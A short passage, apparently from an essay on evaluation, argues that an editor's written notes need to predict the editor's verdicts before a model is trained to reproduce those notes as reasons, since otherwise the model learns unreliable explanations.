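A model can pass this test and still be wrong about the editor, because it may follow and describe a rule that the editor doesn't use. The publisher should therefore show the same altered essays to the editor and have a reader predict the editor's verdicts from the editor's own notes. If those predictions fail, the notes are a poor guide to the editor's criteria, and a model trained to reproduce the notes will learn to give the same unreliable reasons.
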